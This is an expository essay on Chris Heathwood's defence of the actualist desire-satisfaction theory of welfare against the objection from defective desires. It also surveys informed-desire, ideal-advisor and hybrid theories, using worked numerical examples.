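# The Problem of Defective Desires: Chris Heathwood's Defence of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare

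## The desire-satisfaction theory and the objection from defective desires

The desire-satisfaction theory of welfare is the view that a person's life goes well for them to the extent that they get what they want. On this view, only the satisfaction of desires is good in itself for someone, and only their frustration is bad in itself. A similar view appears in Hobbes, and in the twentieth century the theory became a working assumption of economics and one of the main positions in moral philosophy.

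The problem of defective desires is the objection to the desire-satisfaction theory that people often want things out of ignorance or weakness of will, or because an advertiser persuaded them, and that getting those things seems to leave them no better off. Many philosophers have concluded that the theory should count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Chris Heathwood (2005) argued that the objection gives no reason to change even a very simple version of the theory.

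### What a theory of welfare identifies, and why desire

Welfare, or well-being, is how well things go for a person. A theory of welfare is supposed to identify what is good or bad in itself for someone, rather than what causes people to do well. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, gives the examples of clean water and house fires, which make a great difference to people but only by way of other things that are good or bad for them more directly. The theory should also include some rule about amounts of welfare, because people want to compare lives and the outcomes of a choice.

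Welfare is also only one of the scales on which people rank lives. Heathwood's doctoral dissertation, *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2005), lists others, among them moral virtue, achievement, dignity and how much good the life did for other people. A life may rank low on several of these and still go well for the person living it. Philosophers test theories of welfare mostly against their reactions to imagined lives, but someone who recoils from a life may be reacting to its lack of dignity or virtue rather than to low welfare.

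The usual classification of theories of welfare comes from *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire theorists hold that it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them.

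The best-known philosophical reason for basing welfare on desire comes from Peter Railton, who wrote in 1986 that whatever is good in itself for a person must have some connection with what that person would find compelling or attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware". He thought it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it might fail to engage him in any such way. In *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, Fanciullo illustrates the appeal of this thought with the case of Ann, whose job is tedious and meaningless to her, whose family manipulates her and whose religion only shames her. It would be odd to insist that these things are good for her just because work, family and religion are good for most people. Since wanting something is a standard way of finding it attractive, Railton's thought suggests a link between welfare and desire.

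How close this link must be is open to dispute. On a strong reading, nothing is good for someone unless he or she values that very thing. Fanciullo objects that infants and cats do not seem capable of valuing anything, yet some things are plainly good for them. He prefers a weaker reading, on which the person need only have some positive feeling in connection with the thing. He argues that hedonists and objective list theorists can accept this reading as readily as desire theorists can. If he is right, Railton's idea rules out some theories but does not establish that satisfied desire is the only thing good for us. Railton's qualification about being rational and aware also leaves room for a theory of informed desires, which many critics of the simple theory went on to adopt.

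Another attraction of the theory is that it can explain why many people think it would be a mistake to plug into Robert Nozick's imagined experience machine, which would give its user any experiences at all, for life. Someone who wants to write a great novel does not get what she wants by hallucinating that she has written one. Heathwood adds that the theory allows for very different good lives, and that it suits people who dislike being told what is good for them regardless of what they want. It also covers animals and small children, who have desires even if they don't lead a life of contemplation.

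Economists had a more practical motive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, they turned to preferences because pleasure is hard to measure and to compare between people, whereas choices reveal preferences. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* recounts that A. C. Pigou still held in 1920 that welfare consists of states of consciousness, and used desires only to assign money values to them. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated satisfied preference as welfare itself. But ease of measurement shows at most that preferences are useful evidence about welfare, not that satisfying them is what welfare consists of. Among philosophers, objective list theories now have far more adherents than desire theories.

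### The simple actualist theory

The theory that Heathwood defends against the objection is deliberately plain. It is an actualist theory, which means that it counts the desires a person in fact has. He takes every desire to be a desire that something be the case. The desire is satisfied when that thing is the case, and frustrated when it is not. The theory then consists of three claims:

- Every satisfaction of a basic desire is good in itself for the person who has the desire, and every frustration of one is bad in itself for that person.
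- A satisfaction is as good as the desire is intense, and a frustration is as bad as the desire is intense.
- The welfare in a life, or in a stretch of a life, is the sum of the values of all the satisfactions and frustrations in it.

Because the intensity of a desire can change while a person is getting what he wants, Heathwood suggests treating desires as lasting only for an instant or a very brief interval, so that each has a single intensity. For any such interval the theory then comes to this:

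welfare = (s₁ + s₂ + …) − (f₁ + f₂ + …)

Here each *s* is the intensity of a basic desire that is satisfied during the interval, and each *f* is the intensity of one that is frustrated. The welfare in a whole life is the sum of the welfare in all its intervals.

Suppose a woman spends an evening at a concert, which we can divide roughly into two intervals. In the first, she wants at intensity 7 to be hearing the band, and she is. She also wants at intensity 3 for her friend to be there, but the friend is late, so the interval is worth 7 − 3 = 4. In the second, the friend has arrived but her desire to hear the band has dropped to 5, so the interval is worth 5 + 3 = 8, and the whole evening is worth 12. If she had instead stayed in with a book that she wanted to be reading at intensity 4 throughout, and had wanted nothing else, the evening would have been worth 4 + 4 = 8. As Parfit notes, the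 choice of unit makes no difference, provided that we can compare the strengths of desires.

The comparison values the evening at home by the desires she would have had there. Parfit shows why this is necessary. Suppose someone stays in to read *King Lear* and is glad of it all evening, but would have been just as glad to be at a party if he had gone. If we valued both evenings by the desires he has on the evening he chooses, whichever evening he chose would come out better. We avoid this by valuing each alternative by the desires he would have in it. If he would be only mildly glad at the party but very glad reading the play, then staying in is better for him.

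Only basic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake rather than as a means, count toward the sum. Heathwood wants to turn on his CD player only because he wants to hear the Pixies, so if the machine comes on but no music follows, he has gained nothing. All sides in the debate seem to accept this restriction, although Heathwood later raised a doubt about it. If a father wants to see top marks on his son's report card and does, that seems good for him, even though he may have wanted the marks only as a means to something else. A desire theorist could reply that the father also has a basic desire that his son do well at school, and that he benefits because this desire is satisfied. The reply is plausible for most fathers, but it depends on finding a suitable basic desire in each case.

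Heathwood also requires concurrence, which means that a desire is satisfied only while the person both wants the thing and has it. If someone wants fame today but gets it tomorrow, when he no longer cares, his desire for fame was never satisfied. Years of longing beforehand therefore add nothing by themselves to his welfare. How much he benefits depends on how strong his desire is while he both has the thing and wants it, and on how long that lasts.

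Suppose a man wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, but on the day is strongly averse to it. The concurrence requirement sensibly implies that pushing him out of the plane for the sake of his earlier self would not benefit him. R. M. Hare had proposed much the same restriction, counting only desires at a time for how things are at that time. But suppose the man then spends years wishing he had jumped. Heathwood grants that it may have been in his interest to force himself, but a strict concurrence requirement gives those later wishes no weight, because they are about something already past.

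The theory does not require a person to know that a desire has been satisfied. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it. The unrestricted theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he finds implausible. Heathwood considers such cases, in which the thing desired is remote from the person's life, a better objection than the one from defective desires, and because of them he thinks the simple theory is probably false. He therefore argues only that the popular objection from defective desires fails, even against an unrefined version of the theory.

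### Summing desires or preferring a whole life

The third claim makes this a summative theory, which adds up the satisfactions and frustrations of all of a person's basic desires. Parfit thought a global theory more plausible. Such a theory counts only global desires, which are desires about one's whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. On this theory, the best life for someone is roughly the one they would most prefer to lead. The two theories can rank lives differently, because a person may prefer a life that contains less total satisfaction.

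Parfit imagines a choice between fifty years of extremely high quality, full of love and achievement, and a life of indefinite length that is always barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. On a summative theory, the second life is better if it lasts long enough, because each extra day adds a little value. Parfit does not believe this, and he expects he would prefer the fifty years whichever life he had.

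Heathwood has two replies. If Parfit would spend the long life wishing that he had the short one, that wish is also a desire, and a summative theory counts it. Its strong frustration every day could easily outweigh the small pleasures of the long life. If he would have no such wish, there is an argument that the long life really is better. Almost anyone would prefer a hundred years, each 95 per cent as good, to the original fifty, and the hundred years contain 1.9 times as much welfare in total. The same step, doubling the length and taking another 5 per cent off the quality of each year, can then be repeated. If each life is better than the one before it, the last is better than the first, no matter how drab its individual days are.

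The second reply will persuade only those who accept every step. Someone who is quite sure that the drab life is worse can take that as a reason to think one of the steps is mistaken, even if they can't say which. But global theories also face a difficulty, because many people rarely form preferences about their lives as wholes, and animals and infants presumably never do. A theory that counts only such preferences can explain little about how well their lives go.

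### The objection

Heathwood collects seven kinds of desire that critics have called defective:

- Ill-informed desires, which a person would lose on learning some relevant fact.
- Irrational desires, which persist although the person knows that they go against his or her long-term interest.
- Base desires, whose objects are degrading or depraved.
- Poorly cultivated desires, for mediocre things in place of finer ones.
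- Pointless desires, for things that seem to have no worth at all.
- Artificially aroused desires, which marketing or some similar process has produced.
- The desire to be badly off, which a person may have out of guilt.

The complaint varies with the kind of desire. For ill-informed and irrational desires, it is mainly about their consequences. For base, poorly cultivated and pointless desires, it is about the thing desired. The idea may be that some things are worthier of desire than others and that getting the worthier things does a person more good. Parents seem to assume something like this when they encourage some tastes in their children and discourage others. Artificially aroused desires are suspect because of their origin, and the desire to be badly off is peculiar because its object is the opposite of welfare.

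Heathwood puts all of these complaints into one form, which he calls the Main Argument:

1. Some desires are defective: satisfying them does not make the person who has them better off.
2. If the actualist desire-satisfaction theory is true, no desires are defective.
3. So the actualist desire-satisfaction theory is false.

Several prominent writers on welfare thought that an argument of this kind succeeds. Robert Adams called the problem "the gravest disadvantage of the theory", and James Griffin called the objection "overwhelming". Fred Feldman, who supervised Heathwood's dissertation but did not share his sympathy for the theory, considered it "the central problem" for actualism. Richard Kraut also endorsed the objection, and Heathwood cites Elizabeth Anderson, Richard Brandt, Thomas Carson, Shelly Kagan and Thomas Schwartz as others who did.

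The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of the theory has to reject one of them. Both look plausible at first, because the seven kinds of desire supply apparent examples for the first premise, and the second seems to restate the theory's own claim that every satisfaction of a basic desire is good for the person. But the argument works only if "better off" means the same thing in both premises. The phrase can refer either to what is good in itself for someone or to how the person's life turns out once all the effects are counted.

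## Counting only informed desires

Most desire theorists have accepted the Main Argument and changed the theory. Its conclusion is only that the actualist version is false, so they can still hold that welfare consists in getting what one would want if better informed.

Heathwood illustrates the move with a man who is dying to eat a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. The man wants to eat the pie for its own sake, which distinguishes the case from Bernard Williams's famous example of a man who wants to drink what is in a glass because he thinks it is gin, when it is petrol. The simple theory already handles Williams's case, because the man wants the contents of the glass only as a means to drinking gin, and only basic desires count. If the man with the allergy knew what the pie would do to him, he would probably stop wanting it,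 so an informed-desire theory does not count eating it as good for him.

### From a perfect forecast to an ideal advisor

Every version of the informed-desire theory starts with a person's current desires, corrects something about how they came to have them, and ends with a new set of desires that is supposed to determine what is good for that person.

Henry Sidgwick gave an early version of the informed-desire view in *The Methods of Ethics*, though he did not finally accept it. In his version, the desires that count are those a person would have given a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting each thing would be like. The forecast has to be emotional because someone can know all the medical facts about an allergy without appreciating how it would feel. The more strongly the person would then desire something within his reach, the better it is for him.

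John Rawls took up Sidgwick's idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) but applied it to whole lives. A person who knows all the relevant facts imagines living out various long-term plans and chooses the one that would best realise his more fundamental desires. That single plan determines what is good for him. This process mostly corrects how he would realise his fundamental desires, so someone with an odd fundamental desire may well end up with an odd plan.

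Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), thought of the correction as a kind of therapy in which the person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly. A woman who has feared all dogs since one bit her in childhood might find that the fear fades as she dwells on how rarely dogs bite. The desires that count are those that would survive this treatment or arise from it. Brandt considers only the causal effect of the facts on the desires, not whether any desire is worthy.

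All three versions face a difficulty that James Griffin raised in 1986. Griffin agreed that he would want many different things if he fully appreciated what was on offer, but he might not be glad to get them as he is. Caviar would not benefit him now, for example, because he has not trained his palate. Yet if his informed self would want caviar, the theory seems to imply that he benefits from eating it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the similar case of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned the joy of proving theorems and wants to tackle a hard mathematical problem. That desire has little to do with what would make the labourer's life good. Railton's complaint about an alienated conception of someone's good seems to apply here too, since an informed self's tastes can be foreign to the actual person.

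Railton's theory is designed to avoid this. We imagine the person fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances, and free of mistakes in reasoning. We then ask what he would want his actual, uninformed self to want, rather than what he would want for himself. Philosophers call this informed self an ideal advisor. The advisor bases his advice on the actual person's situation and character as well as his desires. For example, Griffin's advisor might love caviar but still want the actual Griffin to have toast.

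### What the advisor would want for us

Being well informed does not make a person kind. Heathwood imagines that Griffin's advisor finds the actual Griffin's ignorance pathetic and feels only disdain for him. The advisor might think that anyone so uncultivated deserves to be shot, or should get the caviar anyway. If the advisor's wishes determine what is good for Griffin, then being shot would be good for him, which is absurd. We could stipulate, in Richard Arneson's phrase, that the advisor's "sole aim is to advance the well-being of the advisee". But then the theory is circular, because what is good for a person would be what someone who wants what is good for that person would want him to get.

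Most people probably care about themselves and would still do so if they were informed, so a defender might answer that no stipulation is necessary. But a theory of welfare also has to cover people who hate themselves, and a desire to be badly off is one of the seven kinds of desire that created the problem.

The difficulty arises even without contempt. As Shemmer points out, if John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, we learn about John's goals but not about what is good for the neighbour. An advisor likewise has his own goals, shaped by experiences the actual person never had. He has to adjust what he wants for himself to fit the actual person, and Railton's account gives no rule for doing so. A rule that he want the same things for the actual person as for himself, except those the actual person would not much enjoy, such as expensive wine, would rely on the notions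 of pleasure and well-being that the theory was supposed to explain.

Shemmer tries conditions that do not mention welfare. The advice must be reasonable, and the advisor must be able in principle to justify it to the actual person, or at least to someone that person has reason to trust. Suppose an advisor has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permitted but did not require. Under these conditions, he cannot want his actual self to convert if converting would be unreasonable from the actual self's point of view. Shemmer thinks that conditions like these make the account coherent, but that it then no longer matches what we ordinarily regard as part of someone's well-being.

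### Whether one mind could compare every life

An advisor also has to know what each available life would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this makes the approach unworkable. Gwern's *Against Utilitarianism* summarizes the argument on the forum LessWrong. The advisor might learn about the lives from descriptions, but some experiences may contain information that nobody can get without having them. In that case, he would have to live the lives himself. If he lives them one after another and remembers them all, the later ones are no longer the lives he was meant to assess. In Sobel's example, someone who remembers many kisses cannot find out what a given kiss would have been like for a person who had never kissed anyone. If the advisor instead forgets each life before starting the next, he can judge each from the inside, but his judgments may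 conflict and he can never compare the lives directly.

Connie Rosati made a related argument in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, choosing licorice ice cream over peach leaves a person's tastes as they were. But a person who must choose between living in close sympathy with other people and living in "resolute obtuseness" is also deciding whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. To appreciate either life fully, one must already be a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would be so changeable that he would have no character of his own from which to prefer one. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to vexing problems, but not that the advisor is impossible.

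Gwern replies that Sobel's argument requires an advisor who never errs, and that no way of making moral judgments meets that standard. A commenter on the post adds that if some informed versions of a person would choose one life and some another, we could just accept that neither life is better. Both replies are sensible for a method of making decisions, but they help the informed-desire theory less. On that theory the advisor's wishes are what make a life good, so a theorist who settles for a partly informed advisor has to say how much information is enough. Norlin suggests that an account requiring only what a person is capable of knowing might satisfy Rosati. But if nobody could have detected the cherry allergy in advance, the man would still want the pie, and the original problem would return.

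Rosati also asked why the advisor's verdict should matter to the person it concerns. A woman with little empathy might freely point out her friends' faults. To understand the discomfort she causes, her advisor must feel for the friends, and may then want her to stop. Rosati argues that the woman may be unmoved, just as someone who hates chocolate may see no reason to order a chocolate pie when an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to. Norlin thinks it is an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisors wanted. Many surely would, but perhaps for a reason the theory cannot use. People usually listen to well-informed advisors because they expect the advisors to know what is good for them, but on this theory nothing is good for them until the advisor wants it.

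Rosati also worries that the account ties a person to her current motives, even though her ideals about what kind of person to be may conflict with them. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that such ideals are part of what motivates her. That seems right for ideals she already holds, but the woman without empathy may have none that her advisor could appeal to.

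### Desires that survive full information

Even a perfect advisor would rule out only some of the supposedly defective desires. Rawls himself described a talented man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass. He presumably knows what grass is like, and it is hard to see what further fact would put him off. Heathwood makes the same point about people who enjoy torturing kittens or breaking crockery while drunk. Some critics suspect that theorists who expect full information to remove such desires are tacitly excluding any desire for things that are not good to get. That would require a standard of what is good for people that does not depend on their desires, which would mean giving up the desire theory.

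Someone could know all about his allergy and still crave the pie. The informed-desire theorist therefore needs another reply for desires that persist when the person knows the facts, and if that reply is good, an actualist can probably use it too.

### Why correct desires at all

David Enoch raised a more basic challenge in *Why Idealize?* (2005). If we want to know the time, it makes sense to make sure our watch has a charged battery, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it showed would be correct, and we would have no such reason to look after it. Similarly, it makes sense to correct our desires if they are a means of detecting what is good for us independently of them. But desire theorists think that our desires are what make things good for us, so they need another reason to prefer corrected desires to the ones people have.

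Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, summarises a dilemma that Enoch poses for desire theorists. They would naturally count actual desires, but Enoch thinks this gives hopeless results. Informed desires give better results, but he thinks the good reasons for preferring them presuppose independent facts about value. Fitting our judgments is not a sufficient reason, because one could in principle construct many theories that do so. People's efforts to imagine their options fully before choosing don't supply one either, since on Enoch's view they make these efforts because they believe there is some value to discover. He makes an exception for philosophers who openly propose to revise ordinary thinking about value. Sobel observes that many leading informed-desire theorists present their views in this spirit, which makes Enoch's conclusion much weaker than it first appears.

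Sobel's main answer is that there is something to discover, namely what the options would be like rather than how valuable they are. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, we might have her cleanse her palate between samples and vary the order, so that the taste of toothpaste does not spoil the first one. This does not assume that there is a flavour she ought to prefer. Similarly, a woman might desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. She wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. In Sobel's view, her desire is not really for the option as it is, so a theory based on what people want has good reason to discount it. He does not think this makes her good alien to her. Visitors to a town happily ask the locals where to eat, without feeling threatened by the desires they will form on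 hearing the answer.

Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel does seem to have found a reason for correcting desires that does not presuppose independent values, but it applies more naturally to the marriage than to the pie. The woman is mistaken about the thing she wants, whereas the man with the allergy may know how the pie tastes and be wrong only about what will happen an hour later. He wants the taste as it really is, unless the later illness counts as part of what he wants, and it is doubtful that it should if we are asking what he wants for its own sake. Heathwood relies on a similar distinction when he claims that desire theorists do not need informed desires.

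Another actualist answer to Sobel uses the case of a young man who is wildly enthusiastic about becoming a philosopher. He has a false picture of the career and gets annoyed with anyone who tries to correct it. If he were properly informed, he would instead want to be a political activist, which does not interest him now. Sobel's view implies that activism would be good for him and philosophy would not. The first verdict is alienating, and the second gives no weight to something that matters a great deal to him, which may encourage others to override him for his own good. Dale Dorsey, who thinks that most subjectivists idealize in the wrong place, holds that a thing is good for a person only if he cares about it now and would still favour it when informed. On this view neither career is good for the young man, so it avoids only the first complaint. Actualists answer that philosophy is good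 for him while he wants it, and that the likely disappointment is a reason to help him learn what the job involves. *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) likewise rejects idealization for preferences that people have adapted to oppression.

The young man's case also counts against Heathwood's concurrence requirement. If he stops wanting the career once he has it, Heathwood's theory implies that his desire for it was never satisfied. But it is not clear that a career he does not yet have is already doing him good. He wants to be reading and arguing about philosophy, and those desires are satisfied when he does so. We can also have reasons to respect his choice that have nothing to do with his welfare.

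An actualist can also handle the two examples Sobel uses to introduce the need for informed desires: the doomed marriage, and pineapple, which someone may have no desire to eat although he would love it if he tried it. On the simple theory, the value of each alternative depends on the desires the person would have in it. If he would want to go on tasting the pineapple while eating it, then eating it would be good for him, even though he does not want it beforehand. And if the woman would soon want to be out of the marriage, the marriage would bring her a great deal of frustration. So neither example requires an appeal to informed desires. Eden Lin of Ohio State University also argued that subjectivist theories of welfare can do without idealization, in *Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2019).

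## Heathwood's defence of actual desires

Getting something can be bad for a person in two ways, which Heathwood defines by comparing lives:

- Something is intrinsically bad for someone if, of two lives exactly alike except that one contains it, the life containing it is worse for that person.
- Something is all-things-considered bad for someone if the life the person would lead with it is worse than the life the person would lead without it.

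The all-things-considered test takes in whatever the thing goes on to cause or prevent, and the intrinsic test leaves all of that out.

The Main Argument fails on either reading of "defective", though a different premise is false in each case. If a desire is defective when satisfying it is bad all things considered, the second premise is false. That premise says that the actualist theory leaves no room for defective desires, but the theory allows that getting what one wants may lead to a great deal of frustration later. If a desire is defective when satisfying it does the person no good in itself, the theory does rule out defective desires. But Heathwood argues that no desires are defective in this sense, so the first premise, that some desires are defective, is false.

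### The polluted river and the dentist

A thirsty man drinks from a river, not knowing that it is polluted, and falls ill. Suppose that his desire to quench his thirst has intensity 5, the frustrations of the illness add up to 20, and the rest of his life would be the same either way. Not drinking would frustrate his thirst and be worth −5, while drinking would be worth 5 − 20 = −15. The simple theory therefore implies that he would have been better off not drinking, as everyone thinks, without appealing to what he would want if he knew about the pollution. If the frustrations of the illness came to only 8, drinking would be worth −3 and would be the better choice, which also seems right for someone with a terrible thirst who would get only a slight stomach ache.

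Now suppose that both lives end a few minutes after the man makes his choice, before any illness sets in. The short life with the drink is worth 5 and the one without it is worth −5. Heathwood expects everyone to agree that the life with the drink is better, so satisfying the desire was good for the man in itself and the harm came afterwards. Because the drink is also pleasant, a hedonist would rank the lives the same way, so the comparison does not favour the desire theory over hedonism. But Heathwood only needs to show that the case is no reason to reject the desire theory.

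In a later version of the example, Heathwood imagines that the sick hiker has never heard of a medicine that would settle her stomach. She has no desire to take it, but she is strongly averse to the nausea, so the simple theory implies that taking it would make her better off.

Irrational desires differ from ill-informed ones only in that the person already knows the facts. Suppose a man knows that he needs to have a tooth drilled but still does not want to. If he stays at home, he gets what he wants that afternoon, but later he has toothaches and meals he cannot eat. If he were going to die straight after the appointment whether or not he went, it would clearly be better for him to skip it and spend his last minutes on something he wanted to do. Mariqueo-Russell (2019) defends actual desires in the same way in *The problems of defective desires, dead sea apples, and intrinsically quirky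 desires*, arguing that satisfying an ill-informed or irrational desire brings some welfare, but not enough to make up for what follows.

### Base, pointless and poorly cultivated desires

Pointing to consequences is less helpful when critics object to the thing desired. *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* sets aside fantastical cases, such as a desire to eat razor blades. Its realistic examples, which are less strange than the best-known cases in the literature, include desires for money or fame and a racist's desire that other people suffer.

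G. E. Moore, arguing against hedonism in 1903, imagined people who care nothing for beauty or for one another and who satisfy the strongest possible desires by perpetual bestiality. He thought a hedonist would have to call this heaven and say that everyone should work to bring it about. Directed at the desire theory instead, the objection mixes three claims: that such a world would be very good, that we ought to create it, and that the people in it would be well off. Heathwood points out that a theory of welfare implies only the last. We would need a further principle to derive the world's value from the welfare of the people in it, and a moral theory to determine what anyone ought to do.

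Heathwood accepts that these people would be well off, provided that we imagine the case properly. They never become bored, lonely, ashamed or ill, and it would be a mistake to picture ourselves in the barnyard with our present desires. He still calls such a life pathetic and would not wish it on anyone. He attributes this to its low rank on the other scales by which we judge lives, such as virtue, dignity and achievement. He allows that bestiality may be necessarily undignified. In that case the desire would be defective in itself, but the defect would not reduce the person's welfare.

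Feldman's example is a terrorist who hates children, wants nothing more than to see them suffer, and spends his life successfully terrorising them. Heathwood accepts that this man is well off too. He thinks we are outraged partly because such a horrible person is doing so well, and that a theory on which the terrorist was doing badly could not explain the injustice. This is a reasonable point, but it does not favour the desire theory in particular, since a hedonist can say that the terrorist is well off because he enjoys himself. Much of our outrage is surely also about what happens to the children.

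Rawls's grass counter harms nobody, and Heathwood has trouble finding any sense of "pointless" that would make the man's desire defective. The man wants to count grass for its own sake, so the counting doesn't fail as a means to something else. It isn't bad, as the terrorist's aim is. It is morally neutral, but so are playing the piano, collecting stamps and climbing rocks, which few people would call pointless. If the fun of those activities gives them a point, the fun of counting grass gives it one too. The man's life lacks excellence, but Heathwood treats excellence as another separate scale. He adds that we would probably harm the man by preventing him from counting.

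Heathwood examines poorly cultivated desires by comparing himself with an imaginary twin. He likes Muzak and mashed potatoes, while his twin likes Mozart and masterpiece cuisine. The twin may well have the better life, since mediocre things become boring sooner and people rarely want them as intensely. But someone who can never afford the symphony is probably better off keeping the cheaper tastes. To test whether better music is in itself better for the listener, Heathwood puts both twins in a dentist's waiting room for an hour, one enjoying the Muzak and the other listening to a Mozart piano concerto on headphones. They want to hear their music equally strongly and enjoy it equally. He sees no reason to say that the one with the Muzak is worse off, even if he has worse taste. This seems the most persuasive of Heathwood's cases, because when the twins' desires and enjoyment are equally strong,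 little else could make one better off than the other.

### Whether this makes welfare too narrow

The appeal to other scales can look too convenient. Whenever someone thinks that a satisfied life is going badly, the desire theorist can reply that the person must be thinking of virtue or dignity, so it seems that no example could count against the theory. Heathwood answers that most writers on welfare distinguish it from these other things before they defend any theory of it. He also says that other objections, such as the one from Parfit's stranger, could refute his theory.

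Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, describes a parent whose child does nothing but count grass. The parent believes that satisfying even a worthless desire makes a person better off, but may still want the child to live differently, for the child's own sake, because a different life would be more meaningful, not because it would make the child better off. This wish seems intelligible, and it supports the idea that we can want more for people than welfare. But Stephen Darwall holds that a person's welfare consists in what we should want for them for their own sake. If he is right, and the parent's wish is appropriate, then the child is not doing so well after all.

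Other philosophers connect welfare and virtue more directly. Mariqueo-Russell notes that Simon Keller thinks the ethical value of a life contributes in itself to the person's welfare, and that on some readings of Aristotle the prudent choice is always the ethical one. Heathwood cannot answer these philosophers merely by saying that virtue and welfare are different scales, since they dispute this. His reply does show that our dislike of the terrorist's life does not prove that the terrorist is badly off. Whether the terrorist is well off depends on the positive case for the desire theory.

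### What reasons the terrorist has

If welfare had nothing to do with what people have reason to do, it would be of little use to moral theory. In 2005, Heathwood took it to be undeniable that people have a reason to do what would be good for them, and he accepted that this applies to the terrorist. The reason need not be strong compared with the reasons against hurting children. Still, many people would say that the terrorist has no reason, even a weak one, to do what he does.

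Heathwood weakens the objection by denying that one person's welfare automatically gives everyone else a reason to promote it. He thinks the overall goodness of a state of affairs is what gives everyone a reason to promote it. That goodness depends partly on how well off people are, but also on whether they deserve it, and perhaps on whether their enjoyment has a base or pointless source. So other people may have no reason to help the terrorist. In a later survey, Heathwood acknowledges that desire theorists who take this view may have to deny that an act's benefit to someone is always a reason to do it.

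That is a real drawback, because we usually think that helping a stranger is reason enough to do something, at least if it requires no sacrifice from us. It also means that a utilitarian cannot simply adopt Heathwood's theory of welfare and add up the results. The total would include the terrorist's satisfactions, which would count in favour of what he does even though the children's suffering would normally outweigh them.

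### Hybrid theories

Some philosophers would rather not count the terrorist's satisfactions at all. On a hybrid theory, something is good for a person only if they want or enjoy it and it is worthwhile. Parfit sketched such a view in 1984, and Robert Adams later proposed that welfare consists mainly in enjoying what is excellent. The obvious way to measure welfare on Adams's view is to multiply the amount of enjoyment by the excellence of its object.

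Heathwood tests the hybrid theory with the example of a birthday treat. You want to give your niece the night that would be best for her, and she would love a concert by the rapper Tokyo Jetz but only moderately enjoy one by the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the Tokyo Jetz concert rates 9 for her enjoyment and 2 for the excellence of the music, while the Yo-Yo Ma concert rates 5 and 6. The hybrid theory multiplies enjoyment by excellence, giving 18 and 30, so it implies that she would be better off at the concert she would enjoy less, which is hard to believe. Matters of taste raise another difficulty. If one woman loves bitter beer and another prefers lager, each plainly does better with the beer she likes, but it is doubtful that either beer is excellent.

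A more relaxed hybrid theory excludes only desires for things that are positively bad. It can count the concert as good for the niece and the beers as good for the two women, without implying that the terrorist benefits from the suffering he wants. But it has the same implication as the desire theory about the grass counter, because counting grass isn't bad. Heathwood also suggests that if the niece would most love to go to a cockfight, that would be the best night for her, though not the morally best one. Someone who already rejects his view of the terrorist is unlikely to accept this.

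The theory in *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* lists basic goods, including friendship, health, accomplishment and pleasure, each of which is part of a person's welfare only if the person desires it. Since pleasure is on the list, the theory can explain why the right beer is good for each woman. But the grass counter and the terrorist also get pleasure from what they do, so the theory seems to imply that they benefit too, unless a further rule excludes pleasures like theirs.

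Objectivists complain that on this theory health is not part of the welfare of someone who does not want it. The paper's reply is that almost everyone has stable desires for the basic goods, even if they rarely notice them. A recluse, for instance, may want friends but fear getting hurt. In the few cases where such a desire is missing, according to the paper, there is no compelling reason to think that the person would benefit from the good. If the claim about human desires is correct, actualists can use it too. A real grass counter would probably also want friends and some accomplishment, so his life would contain much frustration. That might explain much of our unease about him, although it does not help with a man who by stipulation wants only to count grass.

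### Wanting to be badly off

Heathwood's remaining example is a man who feels so guilty about past crimes that he wants to be badly off, and punishes himself by taking an arduous, boring and insignificant job. He gets what he wants and is miserable. On the simple theory, satisfying this desire is good for him in itself. But boredom involves wanting to do something else, so his days are full of frustrated desires. If, again for illustration, his desire to be badly off has intensity 10 and a day's frustrations total 30, his welfare is −20. The frustrations must outweigh the satisfaction, since otherwise he would not be badly off and the desire would not be satisfied. Heathwood concludes that the desire is necessarily defective, but only in the all-things-considered sense.

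A stronger desire produces a paradox. Suppose that at some moment a person has two frustrated desires, each of intensity 3, and also wants, with intensity 10, his welfare at that moment to be negative. If this last desire is satisfied, his welfare is −6 + 10 = 4, which is positive, so the desire is not satisfied. If it is frustrated, his welfare is −6 − 10 = −16, which is negative, so the desire is satisfied. The same paradox arises for someone whose only desire is to be badly off.

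Heathwood replies that everyone faces a paradox of this kind, whatever they think about welfare. Someone might want, at intensity 10, that his balance of satisfaction over frustration be negative, or his only desire might be that none of his desires be satisfied. We can derive the same contradictions from these desires without mentioning welfare. Heathwood doesn't try to solve the paradox, although he suggests that such desires may be impossible. He expects that any solution will also work for the desire theory.

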